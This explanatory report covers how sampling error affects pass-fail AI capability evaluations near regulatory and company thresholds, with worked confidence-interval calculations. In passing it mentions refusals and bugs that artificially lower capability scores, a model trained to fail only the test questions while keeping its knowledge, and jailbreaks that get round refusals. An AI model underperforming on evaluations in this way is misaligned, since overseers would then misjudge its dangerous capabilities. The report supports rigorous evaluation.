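# Statistical standards for pass–fail AI evaluations near regulatory thresholds

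## When a test score triggers an obligation

Statistical standards for pass–fail AI evaluations are rules for deciding whether an AI model passes or fails when its test score contains some error. Governments and AI companies have attached duties to the results of certain tests. For example, a model that scores high on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons may need extra safeguards before release, while a model that scores slightly lower may not. But a test has a limited number of questions, so its score only estimates what the model can do. The estimate can easily fall on the wrong side of the threshold if the model's true ability is close to it.

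### Evaluations, thresholds and duties

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. The simplest kind is a list of questions with known answers. Evaluators also give models tasks such as breaking into a practice computer network, ask experts to provoke harmful output (red-teaming), and run uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

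*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines capability thresholds as levels of performance or capability that trigger specific mitigation measures. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025 and that nine of them used such thresholds. The thresholds usually concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

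Most companies describe these thresholds in words. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, is the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. No test measures that directly, so OpenAI sets numerical "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are levels of test performance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, since replaced, had an "alert threshold" for much the same purpose.

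The obligation a threshold triggers depends on who set it. Under OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, a model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and a model that reaches the next level, Critical, also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that internal evaluations and expert assessments had led it to conclude that it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

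The European Union's Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to comply with its AI Act. Developers who sign it commit to defining measurable risk tiers, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. If they do not find a model's risks acceptable, they must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations and assess it again. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies each release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'* (2026). California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their thresholds and to comply with it, which gives legal force to thresholds that the companies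 set themselves. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026).

### A score of 57% against a threshold of 60%

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 200 questions about a dangerous capability. The threshold is 60%. If the model reaches it, the developer must add safeguards before release; otherwise, the developer need do nothing more. The model answers 114 correctly, or 57%. Is the model below the threshold?

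Anyone who simply compares the two numbers will answer yes, and this approach is common. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, a July 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, said that companies typically only compare evaluation results with capability thresholds. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a similar worked example, in which an organisation estimates a system's risk score at 0.18, below its limit of 0.25, and therefore considers the system acceptable for deployment.

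The measured score of 57% describes the model's performance on 200 particular questions on one occasion. The duty exists because of a broader ability, since someone misusing the model would not keep to those questions. That ability corresponds to the true score, which is the average the model would reach over unlimited questions and runs of the kind the test samples. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a closely related distinction between "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because it also depends on which questions happened to be chosen for the test.

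That luck is sampling noise. A model with a true score of exactly 60% would average 120 correct answers per 200 questions, but it could easily get 113 on one set and 126 on another. The model also adds variation because it may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists other sources of variation, including the evaluation procedure and hardware that does not compute identically each time.

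The standard error measures the size of this noise, which is how far chance alone typically moves a measured score from the true score. For a score of 57% on 200 questions, it is about 3.5 percentage points, or seven questions, if the questions are unrelated and the model answers each of them once. The model in the example missed the threshold by six questions, which is less than the standard error.

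A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The 95% interval here runs from about 50% to about 64%. If evaluators repeatedly drew new sets of 200 questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score. Because this interval extends well above the 60% threshold, the test does not establish whether the model's true score is below it. Some researchers want compliance scores to be reported routinely with such intervals. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) calculates them for credit-scoring systems and for an AI agent, and proposes an "uncertainty certificate" to accompany the score.

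A score of 57% is only weak evidence that the model's true score is below 60%. A model whose true score was exactly 60% would score 57% or lower about one time in five, and a model with a true score of 63% would do so about one time in 22.

A verdict can be wrong in two ways. False clearance means judging a model to be below a danger threshold when its true score is at or above it. A model with a true score of 62% should get the extra safeguards, but the bare comparison would clear it on about 26% of 200-question tests. A false alarm means judging a model to be at or above the threshold when its true score is below it. If the model in the example has a true score of 57%, it would score 60% or more on about 22% of new question sets, and the developer would pay for safeguards that the rule was not meant to require.

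No finite test eliminates both errors, and reducing one tends to increase the other. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical certification scheme for AI regulation, acknowledges that some probability always remains that a certified system's true failure rate exceeds the certified limit. It also acknowledges that the cautious bounds that keep this probability small can lead developers to retrain or abandon models that were already safe enough.

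### The coin flip at the boundary

A natural response is to lengthen the test. This works well for models far from the threshold and not at all for a model exactly on it. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, derive the result for factories. Manufacturers often approve a supplier or a production line by means of a capability index, a number that rises as the process keeps its parts more comfortably within tolerance. They measure a few dozen parts, estimate the index and accept the process if the estimate reaches a fixed value, commonly 1.33. Jiang and Yang show that, for large samples,

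chance of acceptance ≈ Φ( √n × (true value − threshold) ÷ σ )

where n is the number of parts measured, σ describes how much the estimate scatters before the sample size shrinks it, and Φ is the function that converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Put the true value exactly on the threshold and the difference in the brackets is zero. Whatever n is, it now multiplies zero, and Φ(0) is one half. Estimates scatter evenly around the true value, so if that value is the threshold, half of them land on either side. In a follow-up, Jiang and Yang's *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026), they call the decision at this point "effectively random".

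The argument applies to test scores as well as machined parts. It requires only an estimate that follows roughly a bell curve around the true value, with a spread inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The share of correct answers on a long test meets both conditions. Only the sign changes, because a model passes a dangerous-capability test by scoring low. The table applies the rule to the 60% threshold for tests of three lengths, again assuming that the questions are unrelated and the model answers each one once.

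| Questions | Standard error at a true score of 60% | Chance of clearing a model with a true score of exactly 60% | True scores with more than a 5% chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | 47% | about 54% to 65% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 49% | about 58.2% to 61.8% |
| 20,000 | 0.35 points | 49.7% | about 59.4% to 60.6% |

The third column is slightly below one half because a score of exactly 60% counts as reaching the threshold, and that tie becomes rarer as the test grows. The last column shows that the zone of doubt shrinks slowly as the number of questions increases. A test with a hundred times as many questions has a zone a tenth as wide.

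Errors near the threshold matter, even though a model with a true score of 60.1% is barely more dangerous than one with 59.9%. On a 200-question test the zone extends up to 65%, where a model still scores below the threshold about 6% of the time, and models five points apart may differ in ways people would care about. The duty also does not grow gradually with the score. In the example, a developer owes either the full set of safeguards or none, so two developers with equally capable models could face very different costs because of the questions they happened to draw.

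Jiang and Yang checked how many cases fall inside the zone, using 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, each measured 32 times. About 11% had an estimated index within 0.29 of the threshold, the distance at which their formula gives a 5% chance of a wrong decision. They then resampled each dimension's measurements 5,000 times and counted how often the verdict changed. For most dimensions it almost never did, but for 7.8% it changed in more than 20% of the resamples, and for 4.8% in more than 30%.

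There is no comparable count for AI models, and the share could well be higher. A factory can stay well away from 1.33, but AI developers keep making their models more capable, and the EU's Code requires them to always define at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached. If capabilities keep rising, a developer will eventually test a model that is close to the next tier.

Comparing a test score directly with the threshold gives a model whose true score is at the threshold about an even chance of being cleared. A decision-maker can make that chance much smaller by requiring a safety margin between the threshold and the score needed for clearance, but this causes more false alarms.

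### When a high score is the bad result

In the running example, a high score is the unwanted result, but in many other tests a low score is. For instance, a regulator might require a model to refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests, or a hospital might require a diagnostic model to get at least 90% of cases right.

Sometimes the same threshold can be written as either a maximum or a minimum. Under xAI's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, a model is acceptable for deployment if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, which is the same as refusing more than 95% of them. xAI also limited the dishonesty rate to below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions.

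Phrasing does not change who gains from a mistake. Suppose a software fault makes a model fail ten questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, lowering its score from 62% to 57%. On the dangerous-capability test, the fault spares the developer the extra safeguards. On an accuracy test with a pass mark of 60%, the same fault turns a pass into a fail, so the developer has a strong reason to look for it. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the EU's Code, signatories commit to giving evaluation teams the resources to inspect results for software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower a capability estimate.

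Refusals can help the developer on both kinds of test. A model that declines a dangerous question succeeds on a test of refusals and usually earns no mark on a test of capability, which lowers the score that the developer wants low. But the model may still have the knowledge, and anyone who finds a way around the refusal could obtain it. Under the Code, evaluators therefore also test, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations.

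Chance errors, by contrast, raise the score about as often as they lower it on either kind of test. But developers may react to them differently depending on the test. A developer who narrowly fails an accuracy test will probably check the marking and ask for another run, while one whose model scores 57% against a danger threshold of 60% has little commercial reason to do either.

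## What laws and company frameworks say about uncertainty

A developer with little commercial reason to re-examine a score of 57% could still have a legal reason to do so. A rule could require a minimum number of questions, cap the chance of false clearance, or set the width of the safety margin. The EU's Code of Practice addresses the problem directly, but it lets the developer choose these numbers.

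### A safety margin of no stated size

The Code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. Under Measure 4.1, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a developer must apply a safety margin when it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate" and allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment or that its safeguards fail. It must also allow for errors in the assessment itself, such as testers not drawing out the model's full ability (under-elicitation), and for past inaccuracy in similar assessments.

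Chance error in a test score is a kind of assessment error, although the Code does not give it as an example. The Code's mention of past accuracy is the most useful guide to how large the margin should be. A developer whose earlier tests typically underestimated its models by four points would have good reason to use a margin of at least four points.

Suppose the developer in the running example sets a risk tier at 60%. With a two-point margin, a model must score below 58% to pass, so a score of 57% passes. With a five-point margin, the same score fails. The Code gives no error rate, confidence level or width that would settle which margin is right. Its glossary defines "appropriate" only as suitable and necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

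The developer's report to the AI Office must give details of the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for the release would no longer hold. But Measure 4.1 does not require the developer to set the width of the margin before it sees the score.

The Code sets no error rate, although it does set other numbers. Developers must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. One possible reason for the omission is that developers may express risk in very different forms, including a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate", and a confidence level has no obvious meaning for a word.

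### Statistical rigour by example

The Code requires full evaluations to have "internal validity", meaning that their results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from methodological flaws. According to the glossary, developers may show this through measures such as large enough samples, reports of statistical significance and power, and repeated runs under different conditions. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when one exists.

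These methods are sensible, but the Code lists them only as examples and gives no numbers for them. The number of questions needed depends on how close the model's score is to the threshold. If the threshold is 60%, 200 questions are plenty for a model that scores 30% but too few for one that scores 57%.

The difference between a score of 57% on 200 questions and a threshold of 60% is not statistically significant. One developer could read that as a lack of evidence that the model has reached the threshold, and another as a lack of evidence that it is below. Which reading applies depends on who bears the burden of proof, which the glossary does not specify.

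The reporting rules also do not require standard errors, confidence intervals or the number of runs. Under Measure 7.3, developers must report all relevant evaluation results, explain how they ran and scored the tests, and show how the scores compare across model versions. The Code is more explicit about uncertainty in forecasts. When developers estimate the date by which they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached, they may give a range or a probability distribution, and they must explain the underlying uncertainties.

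A stricter standard could still emerge without any change to the text. Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond accepted best practice. If leading developers and government institutes start routinely reporting error bars, the AI Office could argue that a score without them no longer meets this requirement.

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, developers carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations that need not meet the standards for full evaluations. They run these tests at trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development or other criteria. Developers use the results to help decide whether to start a deeper assessment, so a noisy result could delay a rigorous test. Whatever the result, the Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, although that assessment may reuse earlier work that is still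 appropriate.

### Scoring no higher than a reference model

Appendix 2.2 of the Code lets a developer avoid some duties by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result. If the new model qualifies, the developer does not need to obtain independent external evaluations or publish a summary of the report it sends to the AI Office.

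To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on every relevant benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk.

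Some allowance for error is necessary. If the new model and the reference both have a true score of 57%, and each answers its own set of 200 unrelated questions, the new model will score higher almost half the time by luck alone. With five such benchmarks, it will match or fall below the reference on all five only about 4% of the time, so a strict comparison would deny the exemption to nearly every model that deserved it on these grounds.

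Chance can also hide a real increase. If the new model's true score is 62%, it will score no higher than the reference about one time in six on a 200-question benchmark. To address this, the Code tells developers to allow for measurement errors with "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

The two instructions are hard to combine. A "negligible margin of error" seems to let the new model score very slightly above the reference, while a wide safety margin would require it to score clearly below. The first phrase could also mean that the benchmarks must be long enough to make the error negligible, but the appendix calls for "light-weight" benchmarks. A developer could defend quite different cut-offs under this wording, and a statistical test of "no higher than" would need agreement on how large a difference matters.

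### The 30% tolerance on training compute

The EU sets a numerical margin of error in one place, for estimates of training compute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high-impact capabilities" that bring systemic-risk duties if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers have to estimate this total, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report.

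If a developer estimates 8 × 10²⁴ operations, the estimate is below the threshold, but the true total could be 30% higher, or 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Another developer might estimate 1.4 × 10²⁵ when the true total is 9.8 × 10²⁴. Within this tolerance, any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ could be on the wrong side of the threshold.

The 30% tolerance limits how inaccurate an estimate may be, but the guidelines do not tell developers to add 30% as a safety margin before comparing the estimate with the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if its estimate reaches the threshold. If the estimate falls short, the developer must keep monitoring its compute use and notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold or will reach it.

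Developers can also choose whether to estimate the number of operations from the hardware they used or from the model's design. If one method gives 9 × 10²⁴ operations and the other 1.1 × 10²⁵, both may be within the tolerance, and the choice of method decides whether the presumption applies. Developers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, which would let the Commission question a choice that favours the developer.

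The definition of training compute can matter as much as the arithmetic. Compute used to generate synthetic training data, including data the developer discards, counts if the data is not publicly accessible but need not count if it is.

Mistakes near the compute threshold are easier to correct than a misleading test score. A developer above the threshold can try to show, with evidence such as benchmark results, that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, but it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Compute is therefore a first filter, and a 30% error matters little for a model trained with several times the threshold. The same relative error around a test score of 57% would give a range of about 40% to 74%, which is too wide to determine whether the model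 meets a 60% threshold.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

Most company frameworks set few thresholds precisely enough to apply a statistical rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for quantitative risk thresholds. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

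No company scored above 10% for setting measurable standards for its deployment safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's refusals). This is hard to reconcile with xAI's limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted queries, which METR quoted the same month. The assessors acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement, and they graded written commitments, which may differ from what companies do.

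Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. The table compares thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) with earlier ones from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The cyber thresholds come from quotations in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), and OpenAI's threshold for AI research comes from the SaferAI assessment.

| Framework | Subject | Threshold | Number |
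|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI research | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically | Cost within a factor of 5, or double the rate of progress |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI research | A generation's worth of model improvement, much faster than in 2024 | One-fifth of the time, sustained for several months |
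| OpenAI, April 2025 | Cyberattacks ("High") | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Cyberattacks | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |

The numbers all describe costs or speeds in the automation of AI research, not test scores, but they still have to be measured. To judge whether the rate of progress has doubled, Anthropic needs a baseline, which it takes partly from the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. A rate estimated from so few generations could be very inaccurate, but the threshold includes no required level of confidence that the rate has doubled.

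A number is also of limited use if it is unclear what quantity it refers to. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that by "doubling" it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. The policy's earlier wording could also have referred to the productivity of researchers (Anthropic, 2026, version history).

In its policy, Anthropic says it avoids more detailed rules because AI is developing too fast for the company to specify in advance which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers instead make a "strong argument" for safety. This lets them replace tests that have become too easy, but Anthropic acknowledges that organisations may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

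A numerical safety margin is useful only if tests are precise enough to check it. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a "6x scaling buffer", in effect a safety margin measured by the scale of training. In October 2024 the company disclosed that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions instead. Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, allowed deployment under the existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

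Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit. They point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's describes what a model can do and Google DeepMind's describes the harm that would follow. They propose converting both into expected harm, which is the number of attacks multiplied by their chance of success and the damage each one does.

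This would make the thresholds comparable, but it would introduce far larger errors than a 200-question test does. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their own inputs, such as success probabilities, as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

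### Harm figures in state law

According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk in terms of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. These figures measure harm, so someone still has to decide what test result would indicate a risk on that scale.

In California, much of that decision rests with the developer, because SB 53 holds it to thresholds it sets itself. If the framework in the running example requires safeguards at a measured score of 60% or more, a developer that releases the model without them at 57% has followed its own rule, even if the true score is 62%. If the framework instead requires safeguards unless the whole confidence interval is below 60%, the same release would break the rule.

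Fines can reach $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation remains unclear, according to the SaferAI assessment. The risk of a fine gives developers a reason to stay vague, because it is easier to show that a company broke a rule with a stated error rate than that it misjudged "meaningful uplift". A company's best-known framework is also not necessarily the one that matters in law. Anthropic, for example, addresses the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

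### Enforcement since August 2026

In the EU, the missing numbers have mattered more since the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can request corrective measures, including the recall of a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Signing the Code offers some protection, since the Commission has committed in its guidelines to focus on whether signatories follow it. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Developers may also comply by "alternative adequate means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Those that do can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

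A dispute over the 57% score would probably be about whether the developer's margin was "appropriate". The developer could point out that the Code sets no minimum. The Commission could reply that, by using a margin smaller than the standard error, the developer ignored an uncertainty that developers should consider under Measure 4.1. The Commission could also test the model itself, but its score would be uncertain too, and the Code has no method for reconciling two results on opposite sides of a threshold.

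The guidelines acknowledge that outside evaluators may use inconsistent methods at first, and the AI Office may set out a common approach for them. That approach could specify the sample sizes and error rates that the Code does not set.

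## What a score estimates and how to put an error bar on it

NIST's February 2026 paper, AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. The AI Office would have to decide which of the two a test score should estimate before it could specify sample sizes or error rates. Close to a threshold, that choice can change whether a model passes.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

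Benchmark accuracy covers only the questions on the test, while generalized accuracy corresponds to the true score. If evaluators repeat a test with the same questions, only the model's answers can change, so chance error in benchmark accuracy comes only from questions that the model answers inconsistently. Suppose the model in the running example always gets 104 of the 200 questions right, always gets 76 wrong and has an even chance on the other 20. It will average 114 correct answers, or 57%, with a standard error of only 1.1 percentage points. The 95% interval for its benchmark accuracy runs from about 55% to 59%, entirely below the 60% threshold.

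The interval for the model's generalized accuracy still runs from about 50% to 64%, because a different set of 200 questions could easily contain more that the model can answer. Although the model scored below 60% on this test, its accuracy on questions of this kind may be 60% or higher.

NIST compared ways of calculating the two error bars, using simulated data and the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). *New Report*, NIST's summary of the paper, says that the simplest formula treats every question as a fresh draw from the population. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

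NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty separately. These gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions about the data. The regressions also separate the variation in scores between questions from the variation due to inconsistent answers to the same question. For example, the AI models averaged about 83% on two tests, one of word problems about simple tables and one of judging whether arguments were logically valid. They answered each table problem more consistently, but their performance varied more across table problems. If two tests have the same score and length, the gap between the two error bars will be larger on the test with more consistent answers.

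The gap can be large in practice. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites work by Zhou and colleagues on coding tests that models took several times. An interval that pooled all the answers was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones, so the correct interval for new problems was about four times as wide as the one for fixed problems. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes a simulation based on tests of AI agents that operate a computer. Intervals that allowed only for variation between repeated attempts contained the true overall score 17% of the time, compared with 95% for intervals that also allowed for the choice of scenarios and environments.

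### Which accuracy a regulator needs

Benchmark accuracy has some practical advantages for a regulator. A rule could set its threshold as a score on a named test. The developer and the regulator could then run the same questions and expect similar results, without having to define a population of similar questions. Ye considers the fixed set the right target when the benchmark itself is of interest, for instance when researchers compare two models on the same problems or audit a fixed bank of questions. The EU Code's comparison with a reference model is close to this case if both models take the same tests.

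The argument for generalized accuracy owes much to Miller (2024), whose *Adding Error Bars to Evals* started much of the current debate about error bars in AI testing. Miller, who works at Anthropic, suggested treating the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions, in order to study the skill behind the answers. The reason, according to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), is that the original conclusions should generally still hold if someone wrote a new test with the same mix of difficulty.

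This fits the purpose of a danger threshold better, since misuse would not be limited to the test questions. A developer could also train a model to fail the 200 test questions while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact. Its benchmark accuracy would be low, and an accurate error bar would only confirm the low score.

However, an interval for generalized accuracy describes a wider population only if the test items are representative of it, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. Many tests do not meet this condition. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions, while 27.0% relied at least partly on whatever data was readily available. The paper gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions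 from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Such an exam will use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

If the sample is unrepresentative, the wider interval still accounts for chance in which items were drawn, but it may be centred on the wrong value. This is a reason to define the population and sample from it properly. Benchmark accuracy is still no better as a measure of danger, because a narrow interval around the score on an unrepresentative list is even less informative about what the model can do elsewhere.

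A regulator therefore needs generalized accuracy for most thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the rule should specify it. Otherwise, a developer whose model answers consistently on 180 questions and guesses on 20 could report the interval of 55% to 59% and correctly call it a 95% confidence interval.

### Calculating the standard error

Miller's basic formula estimates generalized accuracy, assuming that the questions are unrelated. It takes the variance of the scores on individual questions, divides it by the number of questions and takes the square root. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the formula becomes

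standard error = √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. In the running example, p is 0.57 and 1 − p is 0.43. Their product is 0.2451, and dividing it by 200 gives about 0.00123. The square root is 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, because 95% of the area under a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Here the interval is 57% plus or minus 6.9 points, or about 50% to 64%.

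This shortcut applies only to right-or-wrong scoring. If a test gives partial credit, question scores are usually less spread out, so the shortcut makes the error bar too wide. Miller found this mistake in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which applied the right-or-wrong formula to fractional scores as well. Evaluators can avoid it by calculating the variance directly from the question scores.

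The formula also needs adjusting when questions come in related groups or when the model answers each question several times. Miller recommends reporting the standard error in brackets beside the score, along with the number of questions. A reader can then calculate the interval without seeing the questions. This matters for dangerous-capability tests, whose questions developers have good reason to keep secret.

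### Why the usual interval fails on small tests

The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, the mathematical result that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. AI evaluations may have too few questions for this approximation to be accurate. Expert-written questions are expensive, and tests of advanced skills are often short. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the examples of a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a machine-learning benchmark with 75 tasks.

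The failure is clearest at extreme scores. If a model gets none of 20 questions right, the formula multiplies 0 by 1, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This implies that the model could never answer a question of this kind correctly, but a model with a true score of 10% would get all 20 wrong about 12% of the time.

For a score of 19 out of 20, the standard error is 4.9 points and the interval runs from 85% to 105%, which includes impossible scores. Bowyer and colleagues found that in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics test, some error bars had zero width and others extended beyond the possible range of scores.

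To find out how often the usual interval fails, Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests for which they knew the true score. They drew 100 true scores evenly from 0% to 100%, and for each one they generated 200 sets of results at each of four test lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated tests. They then measured the coverage of different methods, which is how often a method's intervals contain the true score.

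With 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on shorter tests. Bootstrap intervals, which evaluators create by resampling the answers, also fell short. If all 20 answers on a test are wrong, every resample will be all wrong too, so resampling cannot show how uncertain the score is. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items.

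Errors are much larger than average for models with very high or very low scores. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports coverage of around 92.5% for true scores between 50% and 70% on tests with fewer than 50 items. For higher true scores, coverage was often below 90% and sometimes fell to 60%. For example, a model with a true score of 95% will answer all 20 questions on a test correctly about 36% of the time. Each perfect result produces a zero-width interval at 100%, which misses the true score, so coverage is only about 64% even though the intervals for the model's other results almost always contain the true score.

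### Intervals that work on small tests

Bowyer and colleagues compare three replacements for tests with right-or-wrong answers. Like the basic formula, all three assume that the questions are unrelated.

The usual method calculates the standard error from the measured score, so a score of zero gives an error of zero. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, uses a separate standard error for each possible true score. It includes a true score if the measured score is within 1.96 of that true score's standard errors. For example, if a model scores 0 out of 20, a true score of 10% has a standard error of 6.7 points. The measured score is 1.5 standard errors away, so the interval includes 10%.

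The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses the exact probability of getting each number of questions right instead of the bell curve. It excludes a true score only if that score would produce a result at least as low as the observed one, or at least as high, less than 2.5% of the time. This guarantees at least 95% coverage, but the intervals are often wider than necessary.

A Bayesian interval starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each true score was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues treat all true scores as equally plausible, update this prior with the results, and report the middle 95% of the updated distribution. Given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true score lies in this range. Many people wrongly interpret ordinary confidence intervals this way.

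The table shows the 95% intervals that each method gives for two results on a 20-question test and for the running example.

| Correct answers | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian, all true scores equally plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 75.1% to 99.9% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 114 of 200 | 50.1% to 63.9% | 50.1% to 63.7% | 49.8% to 64.0% | 50.1% to 63.7% |

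The choice of method barely matters for the running example, because the test is fairly long and the score is near the middle of the range, but it matters a great deal on the 20-question test. If a rule set a danger threshold at 10%, the usual formula would place a model that got nothing right far below the threshold, while the other three methods would all allow for a true score above 10%.

In the simulations, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to their nominal coverage even on short tests, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend them over the exact interval because they are narrower. A regulator who wants to guarantee a limit on errors might still prefer the exact interval, because Wilson's coverage is only approximately 95% and varies with the true score. For a true score of 95% on a 20-question test, Wilson's coverage is about 92%, compared with 98% for the exact interval. The exact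 interval's extra width is modest, at less than one percentage point for a result of 0 out of 20.

The Bayesian interval depends on the prior, so it matters who chooses it. A developer who had tested several similar models and found them all harmless could argue for a prior that favours low scores, which would lower the interval. Bowyer and colleagues avoid this by using a uniform prior, and acknowledge that subjective priors are controversial. A rule that allowed Bayesian intervals would probably need to fix the prior in advance.

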